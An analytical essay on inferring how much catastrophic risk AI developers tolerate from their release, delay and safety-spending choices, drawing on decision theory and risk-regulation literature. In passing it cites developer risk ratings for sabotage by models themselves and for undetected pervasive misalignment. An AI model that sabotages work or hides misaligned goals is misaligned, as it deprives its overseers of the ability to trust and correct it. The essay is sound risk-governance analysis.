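# Inferring an Institution's AI Risk Tolerance from Its Decisions

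## Risk tolerance, stated and implied

Risk tolerance is the highest level of risk that an institution will bear for a given benefit, where "risk" covers both the probability and the severity of harm. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants publish numerical limits of this kind. Companies that develop advanced AI systems rarely do, although they test their models for potential catastrophes (help with biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control over the systems) before deciding whether to release them. Those decisions give some evidence of how much risk the companies tolerate. Economists call inferring what people value from their choices rather than their statements "revealed preference", and in 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr applied the idea to the risks of technology. To apply it to an AI developer, an observer would infer the level of risk it tolerates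 from a release, a delay or a safety budget.

Muse Spark, a large language model from Meta, is a typical case. Meta introduced a revised safety policy and a report on the model's testing in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a post of 8 April. In the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta concludes that deploying the model in its Meta AI assistant presents "acceptable levels of residual risks" for chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Residual risks are those that remain once safeguards are in place. Meta attaches no probability to this conclusion.

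An observer can infer some of Meta's risk tolerance from its safety reports. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers a variant of Muse Spark, explains that tests without safeguards could not rule out "high risk" in the chemical and biological domain for either the variant or the original model, and that Meta's mitigations reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the successor model reached the "high risk" threshold before mitigation and "moderate or lower" after it, "and we therefore release" it. The word "therefore" ties the release decision to the rating. Meta releases at "moderate", presumably would not release at "high", and thinks its safeguards lower the risk enough to permit release.

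The observer still does not know how likely a catastrophe is under a "moderate" rating. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the policy behind these ratings, starts from catastrophic outcomes in the three domains, so it gives some description of the harm. But two readers could both understand the word "moderate" correctly and still assign it probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred.

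### Thresholds and tolerances

A stated threshold is a risk level that an institution announces in advance as its limit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wants fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that British nuclear regulation has two thresholds for the yearly risk of death to a member of the public from a plant. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". In both cases the official limits are explicit and don't have to be inferred, though practice may differ.

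An implied risk tolerance is the figure, or more often the range, that an observer infers from an institution's choices. It may not match the number that people inside the institution have in mind, if they have one at all.

AI developers mostly use a different kind of threshold, the capability threshold, which is a limit on what a model can do. Anthropic, for example, separates the ability to help make known chemical or biological weapons ("CB-1") from the ability to help make novel ones ("CB-2"). In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and applies safeguards to match. These thresholds don't specify how many people would try to misuse the model, how many would succeed, or how many others would die. Koessler and colleagues still recommend capability thresholds for day-to-day decisions, because capabilities are easier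 to measure than risks. But they want developers to derive these thresholds from a risk threshold, and they find it unclear whether the existing ones keep risk at an acceptable level. Similarly, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates safety policies, treats one developer's capability thresholds as implicit risk tolerances and finds them not fully quantitative.

The literature does not use "risk tolerance" consistently. Koessler and colleagues use it as another name for a risk threshold. Campos and colleagues use it to mean the total risk from AI that society is willing to accept, which they think regulators should set through a democratic process. A company's decisions show at most how much risk the company was willing to bear. They cannot reveal what society would accept, because most of the people who would suffer from a catastrophe had no part in them.

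### Accepting an option that carries risk

This is also why Meta's word "acceptable" needs care. A release is evidence about the risk an institution accepted. Whether that risk was acceptable, in the sense that it ought to be permitted, depends on matters such as who bears it and what they get in return, which a list of past releases does not settle.

A level of risk does not fully describe what someone accepts. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, argued that acceptable-risk problems are decision problems, in which somebody chooses between alternatives and the choice depends on which alternatives are available and on what the chooser values and believes. It concluded that "there is no single all-purpose number" for the risk a society accepts. It also examined methods that draw guidance from historical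 precedent, which it called bootstrapping and which include inference from past decisions. It found bootstrapping to be a fallible guide, as are expert judgement and formal analysis.

The decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff later made the point using driving as an example. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) observed that people choose courses of action, some of which carry risks, rather than accepting or rejecting risks in isolation. A driver sets out knowing that accidents happen. The same driver may take a larger risk to pass a slow car, because passing saves time, or a smaller one by putting off the trip home until well after the bars have closed, because waiting is only a minor inconvenience. Someone who recorded only the three risk levels would infer three different "tolerances" for one person whose values never changed. Fischhoff thought the phrase "acceptable level of risk" might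 best be avoided, and noted that the British safety regulator preferred "tolerable" for risks that people put up with until a better trade-off comes along.

An implied tolerance applies only to the benefit expected and the alternatives available when the decision was made. This limits comparisons between industries. If an AI developer accepted a hundred times the risk that aviation regulators allow, that alone would not prove recklessness, because the benefits might differ too. Fischhoff went further, writing that it would have been a serious indictment of the regulatory process if government agencies had made the same demands of very different technologies. The AI developer would still need to explain the benefit, as Campos and colleagues ask of any AI company that departs from the norms of other industries.

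Anthropic has outlined such an account. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four kinds of catastrophic risk from its models. It rates sabotage by the models themselves and help with known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", automated research as "very low", and help with novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The report concludes that Anthropic's development and deployment of AI so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test". The benefit is mainly that Anthropic stays among the leading developers, which it believes lets it promote especially useful applications, develop safety practices that rivals can copy, and advise governments with some credibility. The company adds that it may have to rely more on the argument from these benefits if risks rise. This seems to acknowledge that a larger benefit could justify a larger risk, in which case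 there is no fixed level of acceptable risk for an observer to find.

The risk tolerance that a release implies depends on the alternatives as much as on the benefit. Anthropic assesses both the marginal risk of its systems, which is what they add to the risk from other developers' systems, and the risk to the world if every developer had similar models and practices. The two can differ widely. If a rival already offers a model that is just as useful to a weapon-maker, one more release may add very little risk, while the industry as a whole runs a risk that no single company chose. An observer who infers a tolerance from a release therefore has to specify which risk the figure measures.

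None of this makes the accepted risk acceptable. The usual cost-benefit test adds up gains and losses across society, and Fischhoff objected that the total can be positive while some people are much worse off. His own, far stricter criterion was that a technology's benefits must outweigh its risks for every member of society. The benefits of staying competitive seem unlikely to meet that standard for someone who never uses the product, though those of a safety practice that spreads to the whole industry might partly meet it.

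### Tolerance in the choice of safeguards

Campos and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no AI developer explicitly sets a risk tolerance. They argued that developers instead define one implicitly through their choice of mitigation measures, and that most outsiders cannot tell what it is.

They state the claim briefly, but their three-part framework explains the reasoning. The tolerance is a cap on risk, preferably expressed as a probability times a severity per year. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a measurable proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of misuse attempts they stop. A risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to a harm, connects the three, so setting any two determines the third. A developer that has decided how capable a model may be and how strong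 its safeguards must be has therefore chosen a tolerance, even if no one wrote it down.

Some invented figures show both why this works and why outsiders get stuck. Suppose that a model without safeguards would raise the yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack by *u*, and that the safeguards stop a fraction *e* of otherwise successful attempts. If the attempts are rare and much alike, the remaining increase is roughly

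$$r = u(1-e).$$

If *u* is 1 percentage point and *e* is 90%, *r* is 0.1 percentage points, and a developer that releases the model on those terms accepts that increase in risk. If it had insisted on 99%, *r* would be 0.01 percentage points. But if *u* is really 0.01 percentage points, the same 90% safeguards leave an increase of only 0.001 percentage points, a hundred times less than in the first case. An outsider who knows *e* but not *u*, which comes from the developer's own risk model, can't distinguish this case from the first.

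Campos and colleagues mention a further difficulty but do not apply it to their claim about implicit tolerances. Few mitigations exist for the gravest AI risks, so developers often cannot change the safeguards, only how capable a model they build or release. Weak safeguards may therefore reflect technical limits rather than the developer's preferences. To infer a tolerance from them, an observer has to know that stronger safeguards were available and what the developer would have had to give up to use them.

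### Why developers rarely give a number

A developer could have several motives for not publishing a figure, some of them respectable. One is that the estimates are weak. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's February case on automated research with access to non-public material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of "very low", which is a criticism of the argument, not a finding that the risk is high. A percentage would have needed even more support. Koessler and colleagues add that a numerical limit gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, and that choosing one requires deciding how to weigh harms against benefits and the cost of mitigation. Developers might also worry about liability, since after an accident a published figure could be used in court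 as proof that the company foresaw deaths and went ahead. The public might react badly to any stated chance of catastrophe, however small. Competition could be another motive. Anthropic removed passages from its public risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, some because they might help people misuse AI and others because they were commercially sensitive. Fischhoff, writing about risk communication in general, allowed for the more innocent possibility that the people in charge of a hazard see no need to talk about it as long as they believe they are keeping it at an acceptable level.

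An institution may have risk figures that it hasn't published. When Anthropic ranks threats, it sometimes roughly estimates expected damages by multiplying the probability of each possible harm by its size and adding the results. At other times it reasons informally.

Outsiders can interpret the verbal ratings they do get very differently. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates it "very unlikely" that testing has missed severe and pervasive misalignment (dangerous goals throughout a model's behaviour), and rates catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these phrases to mean 1% and 90%, which leaves a 0.1% chance that such misalignment exists and the countermeasures fail. Another might take them to mean 5% and 60%, which gives 2%. Both readings seem reasonable, although the results differ by a factor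 of twenty, and neither is Anthropic's own figure.

### Release, delay and spending

An observer might try to infer an AI developer's risk tolerance from three kinds of decision, of which release is the most visible. Even when a developer rates risk in words rather than numbers, a series of releases can rule out some levels of tolerance. Anthropic described the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In September 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", and it deployed Opus 5.5 later that month with the rating still at "low". These releases show that "very low" was not the highest rating Anthropic would accept. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the releases may show that it was willing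 to proceed knowing less about the risk, more than that it was willing to accept a known, larger danger.

Developers also delay or withhold models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and that Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called Model 2. OpenAI's delay is much stronger evidence of risk tolerance because the reason given for it concerns risk, whereas a company can have no plans to release a model for commercial reasons or because the model is not finished.

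The third kind is giving up money or usefulness for safety. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily chose a wider margin against attempts to get around its safeguards while it worked to reduce the number of harmless requests that its filters wrongly flag. It accepted a worse product in exchange for lower risk. An observer who knew how much worse the product became and how far the risk fell could use the ratio to estimate how much the company valued the reduction.

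Each kind of decision raises the questions of what an observer can infer from it, how precisely, and whether the result could replace a stated threshold. Koessler and colleagues expect a limit set beforehand to prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, because the company has to compare its next model with that limit. A figure that an observer infers from past releases may not prevent such reasoning, because the observer will have to raise the figure if the company releases something riskier next year.

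## What one decision can show about accepted risk

Suppose an institution must either release or withhold an AI model. Withholding it brings no gain or loss. Releasing it brings a benefit *B* if all goes well and a loss *L* if a catastrophe follows, and the institution believes the probability of catastrophe is *p*. Both *B* and *L* are sums of money. *L* is the weight the institution itself puts on the catastrophe, and it may be much smaller than the harm to everyone else.

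On average, releasing is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*. An institution that goes by this average releases when it is zero or more, which means when

$$p \le p^* = \frac{B}{B+L}.$$

The break-even probability *p*\* is the probability at which releasing and withholding are equally good for the institution. It is the institution's risk tolerance for the benefit *B*. It rises with *B*, much as Fischhoff's driver takes a larger risk when passing a slow car saves more time.

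A single release sets a lower bound on *p*\*. If the institution believed that *p* was 0.01% and released anyway, it accepted a 0.01% risk, so its tolerance is at least that high. The tolerance could still be 0.02% or 50%. A refusal sets an upper bound. An institution that withholds a model at a believed risk of 0.2% has a *p*\* of at most 0.2%. If a company has released every model it ever built, those releases therefore give no upper bound on its tolerance, even if its staff are cautious.

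A series of decisions can put upper and lower bounds on *p*\*. Suppose the institution releases models that it believes carry risks of 0.01% and 0.04%, then withholds one at 0.2%, with the same benefit at stake each time. Its *p*\* then lies between 0.04% and 0.2%. The riskiest model it released and the least risky model it withheld set this range, so more releases at 0.01% would not narrow it.

If the benefits differ between decisions, it is better to bracket *L* than *p*\*, because *p*\* changes with *B*. Rearranging the formula shows that *L* is at most *B*(1 − *p*)/*p* if the institution releases the model and at least that much if it refuses. Releasing a model worth $10 billion at a believed risk of 0.04% implies an *L* of at most about $25 trillion. Withholding a model worth $2 billion at a believed risk of 0.1% implies an *L* of at least about $2 trillion. These bounds put *p*\* for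 the next $10 billion model between 0.04% and 0.5%.

The brackets can also contradict each other. If the institution releases at a 0.3% risk and refuses at 0.1% when the benefit and loss are the same, no value of *p*\* explains both decisions. Perhaps the observer misread what the institution believed, or different people were in charge each time.

The formula also treats a loss of $10 trillion as a thousand times as bad as a loss of $10 billion. For a company that dislikes large gambles, it needs a curved scale, such as the exponential utility function decision analysts use to measure how big a gamble a company will take.

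### Who bears the loss

Take a release that would earn $10 billion and a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. For an institution that counts the whole loss,

$$p^* = \frac{10}{10 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.1\%.$$

If a second institution bears only 1% of the loss, or $100 billion, its *p*\* is 10/110, or about 9%. It would accept a risk 91 times as high as the first would, even if the two agree about how dangerous the model is and how many people a catastrophe would hurt.

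A company can easily be in the second position. Its shareholders lose at most the value of their shares, and victims may be unable to sue or collect damages. If the owners can lose no more than $100 billion, *p*\* stays at 9% whether the catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion or $100 trillion, because the calculation leaves out losses above the owners' limit.

Outsiders can also benefit. Suppose the release also gives users $90 billion of value that the company can't charge for. Someone who counted everyone's gains and losses would break even at 100/10,100, or about 1%. The company, which bears 1% of the loss and keeps 10% of the benefit, still breaks even at 9%, so it is too willing to release. But a company that bore the entire loss and kept only its own $10 billion would break even at 0.1% and would withhold some models whose release would benefit society. In this model, a company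 tolerates more risk than it would if it counted everyone's gains and losses whenever its share of the benefit is larger than its share of the loss.

### Risk that would exist anyway

So far the model assumes that withholding is perfectly safe. If competitors are building similar systems, a catastrophe might happen whatever the institution does. Let *p*₀ be its probability if the institution withholds and *p*₁ its probability if the institution releases. Withholding is now worth −*p*₀*L*, and releasing is worth (1 − *p*₁)*B* − *p*₁*L*. The institution releases when

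$$(1-p_1)B \ge (p_1-p_0)L.$$

When *p*₀ is zero, this is the earlier rule. A large *p*₀ gives very different results. Suppose *p*₁ is 5% and *p*₀ is 4.95% for the first institution, which counts the full $10 trillion. The left side is $9.5 billion, and the right side is 0.05% of $10 trillion, or $5 billion. The institution releases even though 5% is fifty times its break-even probability of 0.1%, because it compares its tolerance with the marginal risk of 0.05 percentage points.

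An observer who ignores the baseline would read the release as a decision to accept a 5% risk for $10 billion and conclude that the institution weighs the catastrophe at no more than $190 billion. With the baseline included, the same release is compatible with any weight up to $19 trillion. Ignoring the baseline therefore makes the upper limit one hundred times too low, which makes the institution look reckless.

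The baseline also gives a company that wants to release a convenient excuse, because it can nearly always find a believable *p*₀ that permits release. If *p*₀ were 4.85%, the release would add 0.15 percentage points, the expected loss would be $15 billion, and the institution should withhold. A change of a tenth of a percentage point in the estimate of what other companies will do has reversed the decision, and it is hard to believe that anyone can forecast competitors that precisely. If the release would push competitors to hurry, the extra danger should also be included in *p*₁.

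The test also doesn't keep the total risk low. A hundred releases by different companies, each adding 0.05 percentage points, would raise the risk from zero to 5% even though each release passes. That may be reasonable if each release creates $10 billion of new value, since the total of $1 trillion exceeds the expected loss of $500 billion. But if most of each company's $10 billion is revenue taken from the others, the releases together may fail the same test when it is applied to the whole industry.

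### Delay and safety spending

Institutions can also pay to make a release safer, by postponing it or by spending on safeguards. Without the baseline, releasing now is worth *B* − *p*(*B* + *L*). If a delay costs *C* and lowers the probability of catastrophe by Δ, releasing later is worth *B* − *C* − (*p* − Δ)(*B* + *L*). The delay is worth taking when

$$\Delta(B+L) \ge C,$$

and because *L* is usually far larger than *B*, this comes close to requiring that *L* be at least *C*/Δ, the cost divided by the cut in probability.

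If a month's delay costs $1 billion and cuts *p* by 0.05 percentage points, it is worth taking only when the institution values the loss at about $2 trillion or more ($1 billion divided by 0.0005). The institution that counts the full $10 trillion gains about $5 billion in lower expected loss, so it delays. The institution that bears only 1% of the loss gains about $55 million, so it releases at once.

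A delay that ends after some months can give both a lower and an upper limit on how heavily an institution weighs the loss. Suppose that a second month would cut the risk by 0.02 percentage points and a third by 0.005, each at a cost of $1 billion. The ratios of cost to risk reduction for the three months are then $2 trillion, $5 trillion and $20 trillion. An institution that releases after two months shows that it weighs the loss at between $5 trillion and $20 trillion, provided it waited in order to reduce the risk.

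Spending on safeguards can also show how heavily a company weighs a catastrophe. If it pays $50 million for a safeguard that cuts *p* by 0.001 percentage points, it values avoiding the loss at $5 trillion or more. Turning the safeguard down implies a value of $5 trillion or less. If the catastrophe would kill a million people and the company cared only about those deaths, $5 trillion would come to $5 million per death. Economists calculate the value of a statistical life in a similar way, from how much money people give up, per death prevented, to reduce small risks to many people.

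These bounds provide some of the information that releases lack. A company that never refuses a release may still pay for safety, and each payment sets an upper limit on its tolerance. If *B* is $10 billion and the company weighs the loss at $2 trillion or more, *p*\* is at most about 0.5%. But these limits all depend on how much the company believed each payment would reduce the probability of the loss.

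### Belief and the weight on loss

Every bound so far has used the institution's own *p* or Δ, which outsiders rarely know. These are hard to recover even from many choices, because for small *p* the choice to release depends almost entirely on the product *pL*. Suppose an institution believes that *p* is 0.05% and weighs the loss at $10 trillion, so its expected loss is $5 billion. Doubling *p* to 0.1% and halving the loss to $5 trillion would leave the expected loss unchanged and shift the value of a $10 billion release by only $5 million.

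Delays and spending are no help if the observer knows only what fraction of the risk a safeguard removes. A filter that halves the risk cuts *p* by *p*/2, so its value to the institution is about *pL*/2, and the same product appears again. The following invented companies face three choices each:

| | Company that counts the whole loss | Company that counts 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Believed probability of catastrophe | 0.01% | 1% |
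| Weight on the loss | $10 trillion | $100 billion |
| Expected loss | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| A release worth $10 billion | releases | releases |
| A $300 million filter that halves the risk | buys it | buys it |
| A $1 billion delay that halves the risk | declines it | declines it |
| Break-even probability | 0.1% | 9% |

One of these companies is confident in its model and takes the full harm of a catastrophe into account, while the other thinks its model is a hundred times more dangerous and disregards 99% of the harm. They behave identically, but their risk tolerances differ by a factor of about ninety. This is a failure of identification, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine a company's tolerance.

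*Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) treats this as a general problem for economists who study choices made with incomplete information. One example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if it is rejected. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as evidence that people prefer fairness. Manski worked out what six types of proposer would offer, combining two sets of preferences with three beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six offer exactly half, including two who care only about their own money and expect that a smaller offer would be too likely to be rejected.

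Another of Manski's examples, about decisions to stay in education, applies almost directly to AI developers. If students ignore their own ability when they estimate how much schooling will raise their earnings, a researcher who assumes that they consider it may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings. In the same way, an observer who believes that a model carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and assumes the developer agrees, may conclude that the developer is indifferent to catastrophe. But the developer may have believed the risk was 0.01%, in which case it could be badly mistaken about the danger and still have a low risk tolerance.

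Economists often avoid the problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct, so they only have to infer preferences. Manski finds this hard to defend, because decision-makers have to learn the true probabilities from limited data just as economists do, and economists disagree among themselves. The assumption looks even weaker for AI catastrophes, because developers have no long record of such events to learn the right *p* from, and informed people give very different estimates.

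### When money is worth less after a catastrophe

The gains from the release differ slightly between the two companies in the table, so an observer with extremely precise data might be able to tell them apart. But that would require the model to be exactly right, including its assumption that a dollar is worth the same to the company whether or not its AI turns out to be dangerous. Decision theorists use the term state-dependent utility for cases where this assumption fails and the value of a prize depends on which state of the world occurs.

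Once utility can depend on the state, the ambiguity is exact. Let *u*ₛ be the utility of an option if the AI is safe and *u*_d its utility if the AI is dangerous. For any other probability *q* strictly between 0 and 1,

$$(1-p)u_s + p\,u_d = (1-q)\left[\frac{1-p}{1-q}\,u_s\right] + q\left[\frac{p}{q}\,u_d\right].$$

The left side describes a chooser who believes *p*, and the right side describes one who believes *q* and whose utilities are larger or smaller to compensate. Both choosers rank every option in the same order, so an observer could not tell them apart by any choice between such options.

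Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, prove a general version of this result. The standard method of inferring beliefs from choices, set out by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954, assumes that a person who prefers to stake a prize on one event rather than another thinks that event more likely. Karni and Schmeidler use an example based on life insurance to show how this rule fails. A person is risk-neutral in the state where he is alive and risk-averse in the state where he is dead and his money goes to others. An event with a 5% probability falls within the first state, and an event with a probability of one in three falls within the second. He prefers to bet on the 5% event when the prize is $100 and on the other event when it is $25. An observer who applied Savage's rule to both choices would conclude that he thinks each event more likely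 than the other.

Fixing the scale of utility gives a unique answer. Karni and Schmeidler do this by treating the first extra dollar as equally valuable in every state, which restores a standard result about when cautious investors buy risky assets. They caution that the resulting "probabilities" need not be what the person believes, and that these probabilities can change with the person's wealth. An observer has much the same problem if they assume that an AI company weighs a catastrophe at $10 trillion, then calculate how likely the company must have thought it. The calculated probability depends on the assumed $10 trillion, and the company's actual belief may be quite different.

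Offering the company's executives a bet on catastrophe instead may not reveal how likely they think it is. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) explains why, using the example of a political expert who expects a certain candidate to win an election but thinks the victory would be such a disaster that she would no longer care about money. She has no reason to bet on the result she expects, so anyone who infers her beliefs from her bets will be misled. In another of the paper's examples, a surgeon believes that his wife has a one in three chance of dying in an operation, and he would give up worldly things if she did. Money would then be a burden to him, so his bets suggest that he thinks her death is less likely than an impossible event.

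AI catastrophe seems close to the expert's case. An executive who turns down a bet that pays $1 billion after a global disaster may be confident that there won't be one, or may doubt that the money would be worth anything afterwards. A second problem arises when the person betting can influence the outcome. A company that stood to collect after a catastrophe would have slightly less reason to prevent it. In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli (2021) cites this kind of dependence on the chooser's acts, along with dependence on the state, as a reason why standard theories fail to give the measurement of belief a satisfactory basis in behaviour.

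### Data that would separate belief from weight

Manski proposes asking people for their probabilities directly and combining the answers with their choices. For an AI developer, the most useful record would be an estimate that the people making the decision wrote down beforehand. The estimate could be a range, which Manski suggests asking for when people are unsure. If the decision-makers thought that *p* was between 0.01% and 0.1%, releasing the model would show that their tolerance was at least 0.01%, and withholding it would show that their tolerance was at most 0.1%. A wider range makes these bounds weaker, but they remain valid.

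Such reports are biased because companies have a motive to give low figures. Koessler and colleagues gave the same warning about numerical limits. A developer that privately believed the risk was 1% and reported 0.01% would seem to have accepted a hundredth of the risk that it knowingly took. Economists have traditionally preferred choices to statements as evidence, partly because people have to act on the beliefs that their choices reveal. Internal estimates that influenced a decision before anyone expected to publish them would therefore be better evidence than a figure in a press release.

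Hypothetical choices could help as well. An observer could ask a company's board whether it would release a given model if it knew that the chance of catastrophe was 0.1%, then 1%, then 10%. Because the probability is given, the point at which the answer changes is an estimate of *p*\*. Baccelli argues in the paper on bets that any complete solution to state-dependent utility has to go beyond actual choices to preferences that the chooser could express only hypothetically. But a board faces no consequences for a wrong answer, so it might well say "never above 0.1%" and behave differently with $10 billion at stake.

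Theorists have also looked for conditions under which choices alone would be enough to identify a decision-maker's beliefs, with mixed results. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (Karni and Mongin, 2000) compares two formal systems for state-dependent preferences. Only one guarantees a unique belief, because the other depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, disputes the common view that the problem is solvable only when the decision-maker can influence the uncertain event. Chateauneuf, Maccheroni and Zank, in *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs through Betting Consistency*, propose a simpler procedure for an analyst advising a client. The analyst uses bets on one event to find the prize the client considers halfway between two others, then checks that it is still halfway when the bets are on a different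 event. This requires a cooperative client who will consider many bets, but an outsider watching an AI company sees a few large decisions a year, each with different stakes.

An observer who independently knew one quantity could infer the others much more easily. If the observer knew how many percentage points a safeguard took off *p*, and the company believed the same figure, the price the company paid would bound *L* even if the observer didn't know *p*. For familiar hazards, engineers can sometimes estimate this reduction by counting accidents before and after a change. For AI safeguards, tests are more likely to measure only the share of attacks that a filter blocks, so the observer can again bound only the product *pL*.

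The observer might instead estimate *L* from what a company and its owners could lose, including its market value and its likely legal liability. With *B* and *L* known, the break-even formula gives *p*\*. But this tolerance comes from assuming that the company cares only about its own money. The release shows only that the company believed *p* was below *p*\*. If the staff also care about the people who would die, the calculated tolerance will be too high.

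### Choosers who make mistakes

Manski's difficulty arises even for people who maximise expected utility perfectly, and it gets worse if they may be making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study machines meant to infer what people want from what they do. They split a person into a reward function, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and a "planner", the process that turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases and errors. They suppose that an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation, which is far more than anyone will know about a company.

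Without an assumption about how a person plans, their behaviour puts no restriction on what they value. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. A planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants is enough to prove this.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation does not help the observer. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Among the simplest explanations are that the person wants nothing and merely acts, and that the person wants exactly what he or she does. For any sensible account of someone's values, another account is about as complex and has the person wanting the exact opposite and being systematically bad at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the account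 most people would find reasonable is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify each bias and its strength.

A company that releases a risky model may have understood the danger and had a high tolerance for it. It may instead have had a low tolerance but convinced itself that the model was safe. It may even have wanted a catastrophe and repeatedly failed to cause one. The record of releases does not rule out this last explanation. Sensible observers reject it because they assume that companies mostly want to make money and avoid disasters, and are fairly competent at both. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and point out that people must share many of them, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

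This result still allows some inference about risk tolerance, because it does not make all explanations equally credible, and the assumptions needed to dismiss the absurd ones are uncontroversial. Choosing between high tolerance and overconfidence is harder, because both are common and a reasonable observer could believe either. Armstrong and Mindermann add that failing to reach an achievable goal does not mean that someone wanted to fail. If a company releases a dangerous model because an engineer misconfigured a test, the accident is evidence about the company's competence, and perhaps about how much it spends on checking, but it is not a decision to accept the danger.

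Biases can distort the spending bounds too. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for ordinary goods. Last year's budget or a competitor's headcount can presumably affect what a company pays for safety in the same way. Dividing that spending by the reduction in risk would still produce a value for *L*, although nobody at the company had valued the catastrophe at that amount.

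### Companies with more than one mind

The model also treats an institution as a single decision-maker with one *p* and one *L*, but real decisions involve boards, executives and safety teams whose members disagree about both.

A hypothetical company has two directors, who must both approve a release worth $10 billion. The first puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.01% and values the loss at $10 trillion, so she expects a loss of $1 billion and votes to release. The second puts the probability at 5% and values the loss at $100 billion. He expects a loss of $5 billion and a benefit of $9.5 billion, so he also votes to release. But a single director with the average of their views would put the probability at about 2.5% and value the loss at about $5 trillion. That director would expect to lose more than $120 billion and would refuse.

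No single figure describes the company's tolerance well in this case. The first director's is 0.1% and the second's is 9%. The averaged director's is about 0.2%, but that director would have voted against the company's decision. Other ways of combining the two directors might do better than averaging, but *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1991) shows that the difficulty is general. A compromise ranking between two people who each maximise expected utility can respect every preference they share, and also be one that a single such person could hold, only under very restrictive conditions, even if utilities may depend on the state.

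Different parts of a company may also make different kinds of decision. Suppose executives release a model worth $10 billion when everyone in the company puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.5%. The release implies that they treat a catastrophe as a loss of no more than about $2 trillion. In the same month, the safety team spends $50 million on a safeguard that cuts the risk by 0.001 percentage points, which implies a loss of at least $5 trillion. No single *L* fits both decisions. The company need not be confused, because the safety team may just have spent its own budget on what it cared about.

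An observer can still read an implied tolerance more modestly, as a description of what a company's decision process approves rather than as anyone's judgement. If the process has approved releases at believed risks of up to 0.04% and blocked one at 0.2%, that record helps predict the next decision even if no director would endorse any number in between. The prediction depends on the process staying the same. A new chief executive or a change in who can veto a release could shift the range immediately, even if no individual's beliefs or values changed.

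## Starr's accident statistics and their reanalysis

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr tried to infer a whole society's risk tolerance from deaths rather than decisions. He suggested that society had arrived at acceptable balances between the benefits of technologies and the deaths they cause "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". People had been driving, flying and mining coal for decades, and governments had counted the deaths. If the trial and error had worked, an analyst could measure the current balance for each activity and learn how much risk people tolerate for a given benefit.

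The method needs two assumptions, which *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes from Starr's paper. The first is that national accident records are good enough to show consistent patterns in the deaths associated with technology. The second is that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to predict what people will accept in future. Without the second assumption, the results would not apply to a new technology such as nuclear power, which had a very short accident record.

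Starr measured risk in deaths per person-hour of exposure. If a million people each spend an hour on an activity and one of them dies, the risk is one in a million per person-hour. He measured benefit in dollars per year for each person involved. For example, he estimated how much lower national income per head would be without electricity.

Starr drew three conclusions from these measures. Acceptable risk seemed to rise roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much to people could be eight times as dangerous. The public seemed willing to accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. People also seemed to judge other risks against the risk of death from disease. If one person in a hundred dies of disease each year, the disease rate is about one death per million person-hours, since a year has 8,760 hours. Starr noticed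 that as more Americans took up driving, deaths per hour on the road fell and then levelled off slightly below the disease rate. Because almost everyone now travelled by car, he thought this level probably reflected society's true judgement of what risk is acceptable.

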